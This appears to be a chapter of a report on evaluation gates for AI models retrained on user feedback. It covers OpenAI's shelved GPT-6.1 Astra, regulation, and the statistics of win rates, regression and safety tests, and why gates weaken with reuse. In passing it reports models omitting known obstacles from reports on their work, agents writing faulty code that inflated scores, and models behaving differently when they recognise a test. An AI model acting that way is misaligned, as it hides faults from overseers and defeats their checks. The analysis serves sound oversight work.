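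OpenAI promised in May 2025 to let behaviour problems block a launch, and its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that it kept that promise than anything in its report on GPT-5. The company announced the decision the day before its annual developer conference, when a new model would have been welcome. But the promise was about versions that do well in live tests with users, and the press accounts of GPT-6.1 Astra mention only internal tests. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny after a series of incidents with its agents, so caution may have been commercially attractive. None of the accounts connects the fault with training on user feedback, and OpenAI said it would investigate the cause.

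OpenAI released a different version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says the company had recently resumed training its most capable models after a brief pause, with their internet access cut off.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's system card, the safety report that accompanied the release. GPT-6.2 Astra and a sister model, Sol, performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. This is similar to one of the faults that had stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra reports its work more honestly than the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra did.

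OpenAI evidently tolerated some regression in honest reporting this time. That isn't necessarily a lapse, since any workable gate allows some margin, and the fault may have been much milder than in GPT-6.1 Astra. But unless a company states its margins before running the tests, outsiders can't tell whether a candidate met the original standard or the company changed it. The system card also reports that the models became less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. OpenAI responded by adjusting when the models refuse high-risk requests, but according to thezvi this solved only part of the problem.

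### When the owner can overrule the gate

A company that writes its own gate can also ignore it, and it has an incentive to do so more often than its users would want. Suppose the company would lose 10 units by delaying a launch. If it released a faulty model, it would lose 50 in repairs and reputation, and its users would lose another 200. When a test gives a warning, the company gains on average by launching anyway if it thinks the chance of a real fault is below 20%. If users' losses also count, launching makes sense only below 4%. Between 4% and 20%, the company and its users want opposite decisions, even if everyone is honest about the risk.

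Pressure to launch can lead a company to openly override a failed test, but it can also lead the company to set a looser margin, choose a weaker version for comparison or keep an inconvenient test advisory. The company makes these choices before it sees the results, so no one has to overrule anything at launch. A relevant test may also be missing, as in HH, where OpenAI had no sycophancy test for the update to fail.

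The commercial stakes were very large when people at OpenAI had to judge whether a partial regression was acceptable in the GPT-6 releases. Bloomberg reports that when GPT-6.2 Astra came out, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and its rival Anthropic was days away from listing its shares. These facts don't show that money influenced the decision to release the model.

A company can make the gate's decision harder to overrule by writing down its thresholds before seeing any results, giving final approval to someone who isn't responsible for the launch date, and recording the reason for every exception. These measures still depend on the company's willingness to keep them.

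In the United States, the maker of a medical device often needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before significantly changing the device's software, which makes frequent retraining impractical. Since 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has offered an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. The maker describes the changes it intends to make, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device. In its guidance on AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks for a risk assessment and a protocol covering the data, the retraining, the performance tests with their acceptance criteria, and how updates will reach users. The maker can then release changes that follow the plan without a new application for each one.

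In effect, the FDA authorises the gate in advance instead of judging every candidate. If an update fails the agreed criteria and the maker releases it anyway, the plan no longer covers the maker, so overruling the gate is a legal matter as well as a business decision.

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. High-risk systems include some used in hiring, education and credit. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such loops. They choose the tests and thresholds themselves. Article 43(4) resembles the American plan. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but changes that the developer specified at the first assessment do not count as substantial.

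These European duties are not yet in force. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. Retraining a general chatbot or coding assistant on users' reactions doesn't by itself make it a medical device or a high-risk system, so OpenAI, Meta and Cursor can mostly set the thresholds for such products themselves.

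## How much a win rate, regression test or safety test can show

An evaluation gate relies on results from a sample of prompts or users. A different sample would give slightly different results, so the gate will sometimes release a candidate that is no better than the deployed version and sometimes reject one that is better. Larger samples make both mistakes rarer, but they don't correct for a biased judge or reveal harms that take months to appear.

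### How many comparisons a win rate needs

If two versions are equally good, each comparison is like a coin toss. The observed win rate over n independent comparisons then varies around 50% with a standard error of 0.5/√n, or 2.5 percentage points for 400 comparisons.

Statisticians usually set two requirements for such a test. If the versions are equal, it should report a difference at most 5% of the time, so the observed win rate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%. If the candidate really is better, the test should detect this 80% of the time, a property known as 80% power. For that, the true win rate has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the cut-off. A true lead of δ over 50% must therefore equal 2.8 standard errors:

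δ = 2.8 · 0.5/√n, which gives n = (1.4/δ)².

Telling 52% from 50% takes (1.4/0.02)² = 4,900 comparisons. A lead half as large takes four times as many.

Before the public launch of Meta's AI characters, annotators preferred each of six new versions to its predecessor in 50.2% to 52.5% of comparisons. By this formula, Nie and colleagues would have needed about 3,100 comparisons to reliably detect a win rate of 52.5% and about 490,000 to detect one of 50.2%. The six results together are better evidence than any one of them, because if no version had been better than its predecessor, all six would have come out above 50% about 1 time in 64.

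The formula assumes independent comparisons, but Meta's annotators judged every turn of a conversation, and turns in the same conversation are similar. If each conversation supplied ten comparisons with a correlation of 0.1 between any two, the required number of comparisons would rise by a factor of 1 + 9 · 0.1 = 1.9, from 4,900 to about 9,300.

Many published rankings fall short of the same standard. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) checked 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard and found 11 whose gaps were too small for the number of questions. On MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions, 4 of the 9 gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten were too small, or 6 after allowing for similarities among questions on the same subject.

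### What a threshold lets through

AlphaGo Zero's gate accepted a new network if it won more than 55% of 400 games, which means at least 221. Ignoring draws, an equally strong network wins 200 on average, with a standard deviation of √(400 · 0.5 · 0.5) = 10. Because wins come in whole numbers, the cutoff is treated as 220.5, which is 2.05 standard deviations above that average. An equally strong network therefore passes about 2% of the time. The table compares the 55% threshold with a rule that accepts any candidate winning more than half its games.

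| True win rate | Chance of passing at more than 50% of 400 | Chance of passing at more than 55% of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | 20% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 48% | 2% |
| 52% | 77% | 11% |
| 55% | 97% | 48% |
| 60% | Almost 100% | 98% |

The 55% threshold rejects most networks that are slightly better and about half of those that would win 55% of their games. DeepMind could tolerate these rejections because training produced another candidate every 1,000 steps. The simple majority rule accepts far more real improvements, but it also accepts an equal candidate about half the time and a slightly worse one about one time in five. These errors add up when a loop tests many candidates.

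A threshold should also reflect the size of the sample. *SFT-TA* (2025), a study of language models that identify themes in text, compared 100 pairs of outputs and required a win rate above 70% over a human baseline. The threshold was based partly on a power calculation, which showed that 100 pairs could not reliably detect a much smaller lead. Even 70 wins in 100 give a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 78%.

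### Higher averages with newly broken cases

A regression test usually compares two averages, which can hide a lot of change. Suppose the old version passes 800 of 1,000 cases and the new one passes 850. The new version may have fixed 50 cases and broken none, or fixed 90 and broken 40. The average is the same either way, but in the second case the product is worse for people who relied on those 40.

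*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls a change from right to wrong a negative flip, and defines the negative flip rate as the share of all cases that flip this way. In the example, that is 4%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the number of cases the old version got right, which gives 5%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) adds another measure, the share of the new version's errors that are negative flips, which here is 40 out of 150, or 27%. Anyone who sets a gate's limit on negative flips has to specify which of these measures it uses.

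Sheng and Lu studied five updates to open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, such as the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points, but each new version failed some programming problems that the old version had solved. There were 10 to 17 of these in the HumanEval set and 17 to 40 in the larger MBPP set. No old version had solved more than 125 of the HumanEval problems in the analysis, so each new version failed at least 8% of the ones its predecessor had solved. In one multiple-choice example, the old Qwen model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and the new one chose the howler monkey.

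One round of feedback training would probably change a model less than most of these updates did. A single release in a feedback loop may therefore cause fewer flips, although releases are more frequent.

It is hard to tell which answers have flipped without knowing the correct ones. On MMLU-Pro, the new model's low confidence was a good warning sign when Sheng and Lu looked only at questions the old model had answered correctly. A flipped question then ranked as riskier than an unflipped one 82–85% of the time. Across all questions, the figure fell to 59–63%, compared with 50% for guessing. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version. This gave a clear net gain for only one of the three updates they discuss in detail, because the old version got some requests wrong that the new one would have answered correctly.

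### Six cases out of 559

Counting flips also helps show whether a change in the average is more than luck. Meituan's customer-service agent passed 93.0% of 559 simulated cases in its first version and 94.1% in its sixth, a rise of about six cases. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired pass-or-fail results, uses only the cases where the two versions differ. It compares the number fixed with the number broken, which should be about equal if neither version is better.

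If the sixth version fixed six cases and broke none, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 3% of the time. If it fixed 20 and broke 14, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 39% of the time. Both scenarios give the same two pass rates, so the pass rates alone can't show whether chance explains the gain. For small evaluations, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a less conservative variant, McNemar's mid-p test, which counts only half the probability of the exact split observed. This lowers the figures to about 2% and 31%.

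Testing both versions on the same cases reduces the number of cases needed. Across the 40 leaderboard comparisons, Kotawala found that a paired analysis typically needed less than half as many questions as one that treated the scores as separate samples. However, a common shortcut for paired data makes three of the paper's five power calculation methods give only half the required number of questions.

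Jiang and colleagues note that the same version can also get different results on the same case, because language models play both the agent and the customer. They count one pass or fail per case and describe retries only for execution errors. Suppose 30 of the 559 cases are borderline and the agent passes each of them half the time. The number of passes would then differ by at least six between two runs of an identical agent about 15% of the time. Running each case several times would reduce this noise, but it would not make the 559 cases more representative of real customers.

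The same test gives much stronger evidence on errors made during the conversations. Conversations with a confirmed error fell from about 36 in the first version to 11 in the sixth. Even if we treat the two sets as unrelated samples, chance would produce a difference this large less than once in 1,000 times. The test was therefore big enough to show the fall in confirmed errors, but the rise in the pass rate could easily be luck.

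A regression test that finds no significant loss doesn't prove that there was none. Suppose two versions are equally good overall, but their results differ on 5% of 559 cases. The difference between their pass rates then has a standard error of √(0.05/559), or 0.95 percentage points. With a 5% risk of wrongly ruling out a loss, the developer has an 80% chance of ruling out one larger than 1.64 + 0.84 = 2.48 standard errors, or about 2.3 points. Ruling out a loss of one point with the same chance and risk would take about 3,100 cases.

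Meituan requires only that the candidate's combined score be no lower than the deployed version's. If the rule used the pass rate alone, with the same 5% disagreement, a candidate that was truly one point worse would satisfy it about one time in six.

Commey recommends keeping a regression set of 50 to 200 cases, small enough to run after every change. A set of this size can catch a large failure, such as the drop from 26 to 9 passes out of 30 that followed one prompt change. But if the old and new versions get different results on 10% of 200 cases, the net loss must be about six percentage points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

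### What zero safety failures rule out

If a candidate fails with probability p in each trial, it gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this probability to 5% gives a 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n clean trials:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or approximately 3/n.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%, which would mean a million failures in a billion conversations. The true number may be far lower, but the test can't show it. To bring the upper limit down to one in a million, the developer would need three million trials without a failure.

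Detecting a change in a rare failure takes even more data. For two versions with failure rates p₁ and p₂, the number of conversations needed from each version is about

n = 2.8² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

Detecting an increase in the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500 conversations per version, so a gate with a few thousand safety tests could easily miss it.

These calculations also assume that the assessor notices every failure. If it misses half of them, the upper limit on the failure rate after 3,000 trials with no recorded failures doubles to 0.2%. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their own error rate also depends on how many errors the first screening step catches.

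Targeted tests give more information per trial about a danger the developer already suspects. Suppose that, as in the simulated therapy chats, only 2% of users are at risk. A random sample of 3,000 conversations includes about 60 with these users. If none of those 60 fails, the failure rate for the group could still plausibly be as high as about 5%. If the developer instead writes all 3,000 trials around such users and none fails, that limit falls to 0.1%. Over a billion conversations across all users, the highest plausible number of failures in the group falls from a million to 20,000.

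Jiang and colleagues build their simulated cases around points where a fact changes the right decision. Two cases may differ only in whether the order system lists the meal as delivered, so an agent that gives the same answer to every complaint about a missing meal will fail one of them. The team counts a decision point as covered only if a conversation reaches it, and warns that having many cases does not guarantee good coverage.

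Developers can't estimate a product's overall failure rate from a targeted test unless they know how often the tested situation occurs. If red-teamers break a safeguard in 10 of 100 attempts, the weakness exists, but the number of failures after release depends on how often users try the same thing. The result also applies after release only if the model behaves the same way in use as in tests, which the reward-seeking model trained on hackable tasks did not.

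### When the judge is a model

So far, the win-rate calculations have treated every verdict as correct. Suppose people prefer the candidate in a share w of comparisons. A model judge picks the candidate in a share a of those comparisons and in a share b of the rest, so it reports

observed win rate = a · w + b · (1 − w).

A judge with a = 0.7 and b = 0.3 is often wrong but doesn't favour either version. If the true win rate is 55%, the measured win rate will be 52% on average. The lead over 50% shrinks to 40% of its real size, so the developer needs about six times as many comparisons (1/0.4²) to detect it as with a perfect judge.

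A judge with a = 0.75 and b = 0.35 favours the candidate, perhaps because the candidate writes longer answers. It reports 55% on average when the two versions are equally good, however many comparisons it makes. If people also judge a sample of the pairs, the developer can estimate a and b and correct the result:

w = (observed win rate − b) / (a − b).

An observed win rate of 56% then corresponds to a true win rate of 52.5%. The developer has to repeat the human check for new candidates, because training may have moved them toward whatever the judge overrates. Commey likewise recommends using model judges for regression testing only after calibrating them against human labels.

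Meta's reward models gave the pre-launch versions win rates of 53.6% to 57.6% over their predecessors, higher than any of the annotators' figures. Such a gap can arise without bias. If 52% of people prefer the candidate's response on every prompt, individual human votes would give it an average win rate of 52%, but a judge that always picks the majority's favourite would give it 100%. A threshold that suits human votes may therefore be too low for a reward model.

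Length is one of the best-known biases. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois and colleagues (2024) compared a model with itself while asking for more or less detail, and its win rate ranged from about 23% to 64%. They corrected for this with a regression that predicts the judge's choice partly from the difference in length, then estimated the win rate at equal lengths. This narrowed the range to about 42–52%. The correction can also remove a real advantage if the longer answer is better because it contains something useful.

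Nie and colleagues try to keep such preferences out of their reward models by limiting how much the two responses in a training pair differ in length and emoji count. The reward models still favored English responses when users wrote in Hindi, so a candidate could have raised its reward-model win rate by answering Hindi speakers in English. Extra comparisons and training examples aimed at the problem cut replies in the wrong language from 75% to 1.5%.

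A judge may also favour a response because of whether it comes first or second. *Judging the Judges* (Shi et al., 2024) found that this position bias depends strongly on the quality gap between the responses. This is a problem for a gate because successive versions are often close in quality. The usual remedy is to show each pair in both orders and give each version half a win if the verdict changes. This balances the bias between the versions, but a verdict that changes with the order provides no evidence about which response is better.

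Win rates can also go round in a circle. Suppose three versions answer three prompts, and the judge ranks them like this:

| Prompt | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | A | B | C |
| Complaint letter | B | C | A |
| Travel plan | C | A | B |

A judge comparing models A, B and C on three prompts might prefer A to B on two of them, B to C on two, and C to A on two. If the developer released C, then B, then A, each release would beat the one before it by 67% to 33%, but C would beat A by the same margin. This can happen even if the judge ranks the responses to each prompt consistently. Xu and colleagues (*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) found that model judges' preferences can be circular and that rankings then depend on which baseline model the developer chooses. They recommend comparing every model with every other and fitting a Bradley-Terry model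 to the results. The risk of circular results is another reason for a gate to include an older version in its comparisons.

### What a short live test misses

Live tests measure what people do, so they avoid the biases of a model judge, but they still need large samples. Nie and colleagues' early A/B tests of V2, V3 and V4 all measured higher engagement, although some confidence intervals included zero. At Meituan, the sixth version's satisfaction rating was 1.7 percentage points above the commercial model's, with a p-value of 0.47. If the two were equal, chance would produce a gap at least that large 47% of the time. This implies a 95% confidence interval from about 3 points worse to 6 points better. The result therefore doesn't rule out a noticeable loss, although Jiang and colleagues describe it as parity.

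Meta's tests lasted seven days, and Meituan's comparisons lasted one to two weeks. People may use a new version more at first because it is new. They may need time to notice that a product has got worse, or to change their habits in response.

Online advertising provides some of the best evidence on delayed effects. Huang, Reiley and Riabov (2018) analysed an experiment that randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners of the internet radio service Pandora to different amounts of advertising for 21 months. Those who heard more adverts listened less, and the effect was three times as large as a one-month experiment would have found. Chatbot users may adapt at a different rate, so the factor of three may not apply to them, but a month was too short to measure the full effect of even a simple annoyance.

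Some short-term measures rise when a product gets worse. In 2012, Kohavi and colleagues at Microsoft described a bug in an experiment that made Bing show very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more adverts. Engagement with a chatbot can rise in the same way when users try repeatedly to get a usable answer.

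A developer can find delayed effects by keeping a small, randomly chosen group of users on an old version for several months and comparing them with users who received the whole series of updates. If Meta had kept some users on V8, it could have measured how much of the gain from the next seven versions lasted. Those users would have missed any real improvements in the meantime, and Meta would still have had to give them urgent safety fixes.

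The results of such an experiment arrive too late to inform the decision to release. In six months, a team with a six-week cycle releases about four more versions, and Cursor at its fastest could release more than 800. The developer can still use the results to change what the gate measures or to return to an older version. Product logs miss many effects on people's lives, so the developer would also have to survey both groups, including people who have stopped using the product.

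## Why a gate weakens with repeated use

In every cycle of a feedback loop, the developer uses the gate to test candidate models, drops those that fail, adjusts the training and tries again. Over time this favours models that pass the gate, even if none of them trains on the test cases. Some candidates pass because they are better, but others pass by luck on those particular cases or because the tests don't measure their faults.

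### Choosing the best of twenty

Suppose a developer trains twenty candidates that are all as good as the deployed version, and a judge compares each candidate with the deployed version on 1,000 prompts. Each measured win rate has a standard error of 0.5/√1000, or 1.58 percentage points. The highest of twenty draws from a normal distribution averages 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the highest-scoring candidate should show a win rate of about 53%, even though it would average 50% on new prompts.

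If each of the twenty candidates has a 5% chance of passing the gate by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. This is true whether the developer tests them in one afternoon or over two years. The figure is somewhat lower when candidates are tested on the same prompts, because their results are correlated.

Selection does help when the candidates' true win rates differ. If those rates vary around 50% with a standard deviation of one point, the candidate with the best measured win rate averages 53.5% when measured but has a true average of 51.0%, so the developer expects a gain of 3.5 points and gets one point.

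The winner's luck can also make the gate too strict. If the developer reuses the same cases and compares pass rates, the next candidate has to beat a score inflated by that luck, so a real improvement may fail.

*Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (Wu and Hsieh, 2026) describes a loop that selects this way at a large online travel platform. AI agents propose changes to the search-ranking model, write the code, train the model and generally build on any change that raises a combined accuracy score. A change with no effect would pass such a rule about half the time. One accepted step contributed 0.002 of the total gain of 0.083, and Wu and Hsieh say they can't distinguish that step from variation between training runs. The agents also sometimes wrote faulty code that raised the score, for example by silently making the model larger. A rule based only on the score could accept the faulty version,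 so the team relies on people to audit the code.

### Losses that every release is allowed

Comparing each candidate only with the deployed version lets small losses add up. If a gate permits a loss of one percentage point on a test, ten releases that each pass can lower the score from 90% to 80%.

If the changes were random, gains would offset many of the losses, and ten steps of one point up or down would typically move the score by about three points. If the training reward instead lowers the score by one point at every step, the losses add up to ten points.

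A fixed reference version stops this. If the developer also requires every candidate to stay within two points of the original 90%, the first two releases pass at 89% and 88%, and the third fails at 87%. But if the developer replaces the reference with the current version every few months, quality can slide the same way, only more slowly.

### How much a reused test gives away

Engineers also use test results to decide what to try next. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse, and it can distort scores on a holdout set far more than choosing the best-scoring model does.

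If the developer fixes k candidates in advance and tests them on n cases, the chance that any measured pass rate is off by more than ε is at most

2k · e^(−2ε²n).

With 4,000 cases, one candidate's score is within 2.1 points of its true value with 95% confidence. For the same confidence to cover all 1,000 candidates at once, the margin grows only to 3.6 points.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how much worse adaptive reuse can be. In its example, entrants in a machine-learning competition submit answers to yes-or-no questions and see their scores. One entrant submits sets of random guesses, keeps every set that scores above 50%, and answers each question by majority vote among the sets kept. With 4,000 questions and 1,000 submissions, the final score is about 61% by direct calculation, although the entrant would still get only 50% on new questions. The best single set would score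 about 52.6%. The majority vote scores higher because it combines the small amount of information each score gives about the hidden answers.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, reduce the damage from repeated testing by limiting what each test reveals. If all the results so far can be written in b bits, there are at most 2^b possible sequences of results, and so at most 2^b candidates that the developer might test next. The formula for candidates fixed in advance then applies, with 2^b in place of k.

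For example, a gate that reports only pass or fail can produce 2^50 different sequences of results over fifty tests. If at most five candidates pass, only about 2.4 million sequences are possible. With 4,000 test cases, this lowers the worst-case error in the next candidate's score from 6.9 percentage points to 4.8. The real error is usually smaller.

Dwork and colleagues also designed a procedure called Thresholdout, which compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the holdout set. If the two are close, the developer learns only that they are close. Otherwise, the developer gets the holdout score with noise added. The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the developer doesn't overfit too often.

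Blum and Hardt's own method, the Ladder, is closer to an evaluation gate. It reports a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a margin of one percentage point, it can announce an improvement only about 100 times, however many submissions it receives. Leaving out constant factors, the error in the best score after k submissions is

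- up to √(k/n), if the organiser releases every score in detail;
- at most (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) with the Ladder;
- at least √(log k / n) in the worst case for any method, even if nobody adapts to the results.

Because the Ladder's guaranteed error shrinks with the cube root of the number of cases, halving it takes about eight times as many cases. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of cases required also grows in proportion to the number of accounts that receive feedback, so three teams that share a gate but see only their own results would need about three times as many as one team.

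All these guarantees concern luck, so they don't correct for a biased judge.

### Less overfitting than feared

In practice, researchers have reused some test sets for a decade with little sign of such damage. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two heavily used image-recognition benchmarks, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11–14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet set and 3–15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 set.

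Recht and colleagues conclude that scores fell because the new images were slightly harder, rather than because the models had overfitted to the old test images. The models kept almost the same order, and later models, whose designers had more opportunity to adapt to the old images, lost less. Each point gained on the old ImageNet test corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one, and to 1.7 points for CIFAR-10. When the researchers used only the easiest images from their pool, they recovered the original ImageNet scores almost exactly.

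Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, provides broader evidence because it scores each submission on a public and a private part of the test set. Entrants see only the public score until the competition ends. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the two scores across 120 competitions and found little overfitting. Even among the best submissions, the effect was typically under one percentage point of accuracy.

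One explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that people are in effect running the Ladder themselves if they ignore new models that don't clearly beat their previous best. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) adds that competing models make similar predictions, so a thousand submissions amount to far fewer independent attempts.

One of the exceptions on Kaggle had a public test set of 90 examples. Another had about 4,000 brain recordings, but they came from only seven people. A gate with a few hundred cases, many of them variations on the same handwritten conversation, resembles these competitions more than ImageNet, so it may also be prone to overfitting. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no overfitting to the validation score in about 60% of automated tuning runs, but did find it in the rest.

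Another reason to be cautious in applying these results to chatbots is that the judge's preferences determine which answer counts as correct. An image of a spaniel has a correct label, and a classifier can't raise its accuracy by making the label more agreeable. A candidate chatbot, however, can do better on every new prompt by giving answers the judge prefers, without being more useful. Testing on a fresh sample, as Recht and colleagues did, would not reveal the problem.

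### Twenty-seven variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, also known as LM Arena, is the best-documented case of heavy selection on a language-model test. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 unreleased variants there before releasing Llama 4. A company could test many variants and publish only the score of the one it preferred. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena.

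Singh and colleagues and LMArena disagree about how much testing several variants and keeping the best inflates a score. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain but report it inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulated gain depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants' scores vary. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes. This is plausible, since a rough calculation for identical variants and evenly matched opponents gives about 14 points. On this scale, an 11-point lead corresponds to winning 51.6% of comparisons.

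Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly replies that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. But this doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who can choose the best of many scores benefits from that noise.

The lasting disagreement is about variants that really do win more votes. *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical note, argues that helping a company find its best variant is part of a benchmark's purpose, and that new votes soon correct for any luck in the winner's score. This is reasonable if votes measure quality. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive a model is to typical users on typical queries, not how well it handles long and consequential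 tasks. The early versions of GPT-4o that did well on LM Arena but hardly improved on OpenAI's science tests are consistent with this, and more votes would only have confirmed their high scores.

Developers can also train on data from the site. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model with different amounts of Arena data while keeping the training budget fixed. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard uses only 500 fixed prompts and a model judge, so the result doesn't show the same gain on the live site. But this makes the experiment more relevant to evaluation gates, since many of them also use fixed prompts and a model judge.

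A gate can weaken even when no test question is copied into the training data. When a candidate fails a regression test, engineers tend to collect similar examples and train on them. The next score then partly reflects practice on those examples, and the model may have improved less on other tasks of the same kind. A developer can check for this by testing the model on new cases for the same skill, written after training has finished.

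### When the judge shares the reward's errors

A gate is also weaker if its judge makes the same mistakes as the reward used in training. Suppose quality, the reward's error and the judge's error each have a standard deviation of 1. Quality is independent of both errors, which have a correlation of ρ with each other. As in the earlier example of a noisy score, a candidate with a reward 4 points above average is only 2 points better on average. The judge's score for this candidate is too high by an average of 2ρ, so the average measured gain is the true 2 points if ρ = 0 but 3.6 points if ρ = 0.8.

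Adding judges helps less than it seems to. If m judges have errors of equal size with a correlation of c between any two, the error in their average has a variance of

(1 + (m − 1)c)/m

times that of a single judge. Three independent judges would cut the variance to a third. At c = 0.5, three judges only cut it to two thirds, and no number of them could cut it below half.

Wu and Hsieh use three models from different companies to judge whether to keep a change, and a person decides when the models disagree on the direction. This protects against one model's quirks, but all three are given the same results. A bug that raises the score could therefore make all three wrong at once, much as Meta's two types of reward model both scored V12 too high.

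A gate can still weaken when training and test cases are kept separate. Jiang and colleagues train Meituan's customer-service agent on production failures and evaluate it on different cases, which stops it from memorising the test. However, the external model that finds the failures also writes the corrected decisions. If the inspectors at the gate apply the same standards for a good reply as that model, they will approve what the agent learned from its corrections. The simulated order record is a more independent check.

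### Models that recognise a test

Test prompts often contain clues, such as invented company names or an unusually easy chance to misbehave. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models whether transcripts came from evaluations or from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the evaluation as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. Newer models may well do better. A model that recognises a test can behave differently in it, though it won't necessarily do so.

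Using a gate repeatedly favours faults that disappear during tests. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 candidates have a serious fault, and in 10 of those 100 the fault appears only when nothing suggests a test. The gate stops 95% of the other 90 and none of these 10. Only 1.6% of the candidates that pass are faulty, down from 10% before the gate, but 69% of those faulty candidates have a hidden fault, up from 10%.

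Training can create such faults as well as select for them. If engineers correct bad behaviour using prompts that look like tests, the model may learn to behave well only on those prompts. The simulated therapy chatbot similarly learned to distinguish vulnerable users from everyone else. This can happen without the model aiming to deceive its developer, as long as it can detect a difference between the prompts used for correction and other prompts.

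Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real conversations, with private details removed. They can also compare how often a behaviour occurs in tests and in live use. If an agent breaks a rule in 0.1% of tests and 1% of similar live conversations, the gate's tests understate the live rate tenfold, whether or not the model recognises them.

### Keeping a gate useful

A developer can reduce the risk of releasing a candidate that passed by luck by retesting the winner on cases not used to test any candidate. In the example of twenty equal candidates, this cuts the chance of releasing one by luck from 64% to about 3%. The developer could instead raise the threshold. If each candidate's chance of passing by luck falls from 5% to 0.25%, the chance that at least one of the twenty passes falls to about 5%. But the required win rate rises from 52.6% to 54.4%, and a candidate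 with a true win rate of 53% passes only 18% of the time instead of 60%. With the lower threshold and a retest, it would pass about 36% of the time, but the retest requires another 1,000 comparisons for the winner.

Private test cases stay useful longer if the developer uses them rarely. A team might test every candidate on one set and keep a second set for the few finalists. It would replace both sets regularly, each time rerunning the deployed version and the fixed reference on the new cases. The team must also keep test prompts out of the product's logs. Singh and colleagues note that companies that serve their own models on Chatbot Arena can collect every prompt those models receive. An internal test can leak in the same way.

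The developer should also record every candidate it tests, even those it abandons. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena publish the scores of all submitted variants and limit each company to, for example, three at a time. In its reply, LMArena did not adopt that limit, but it promised to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes arrive if the company tested more than ten variants in parallel. Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first response did not address the problem of choosing the best of many variants. With a similar record inside a company, the person who approves a release could see whether a 53% win rate came from one attempt or from twenty.

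Disagreement between judges is a useful warning, as it would have been for Meta's V12, but agreement is weaker evidence because judges can make the same mistakes. A developer learns more from a second judge that is likely to make different mistakes from the first, such as a specialist who checks the facts or a program that inspects what an agent actually did.

Outside evaluators can bring different cases and have less reason to want a release to pass, but companies can still learn to select for their scores, as they did with Chatbot Arena's votes. An outside gate weakens just as an in-house one does if the evaluator returns detailed scores after every attempt. Reporting only pass or fail would reveal less about the test, but it would also make faults harder for engineers to fix. The evaluator could reveal some of the failed cases in full, retire them from the test and write replacements.

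## Changes to training that reduce the drift

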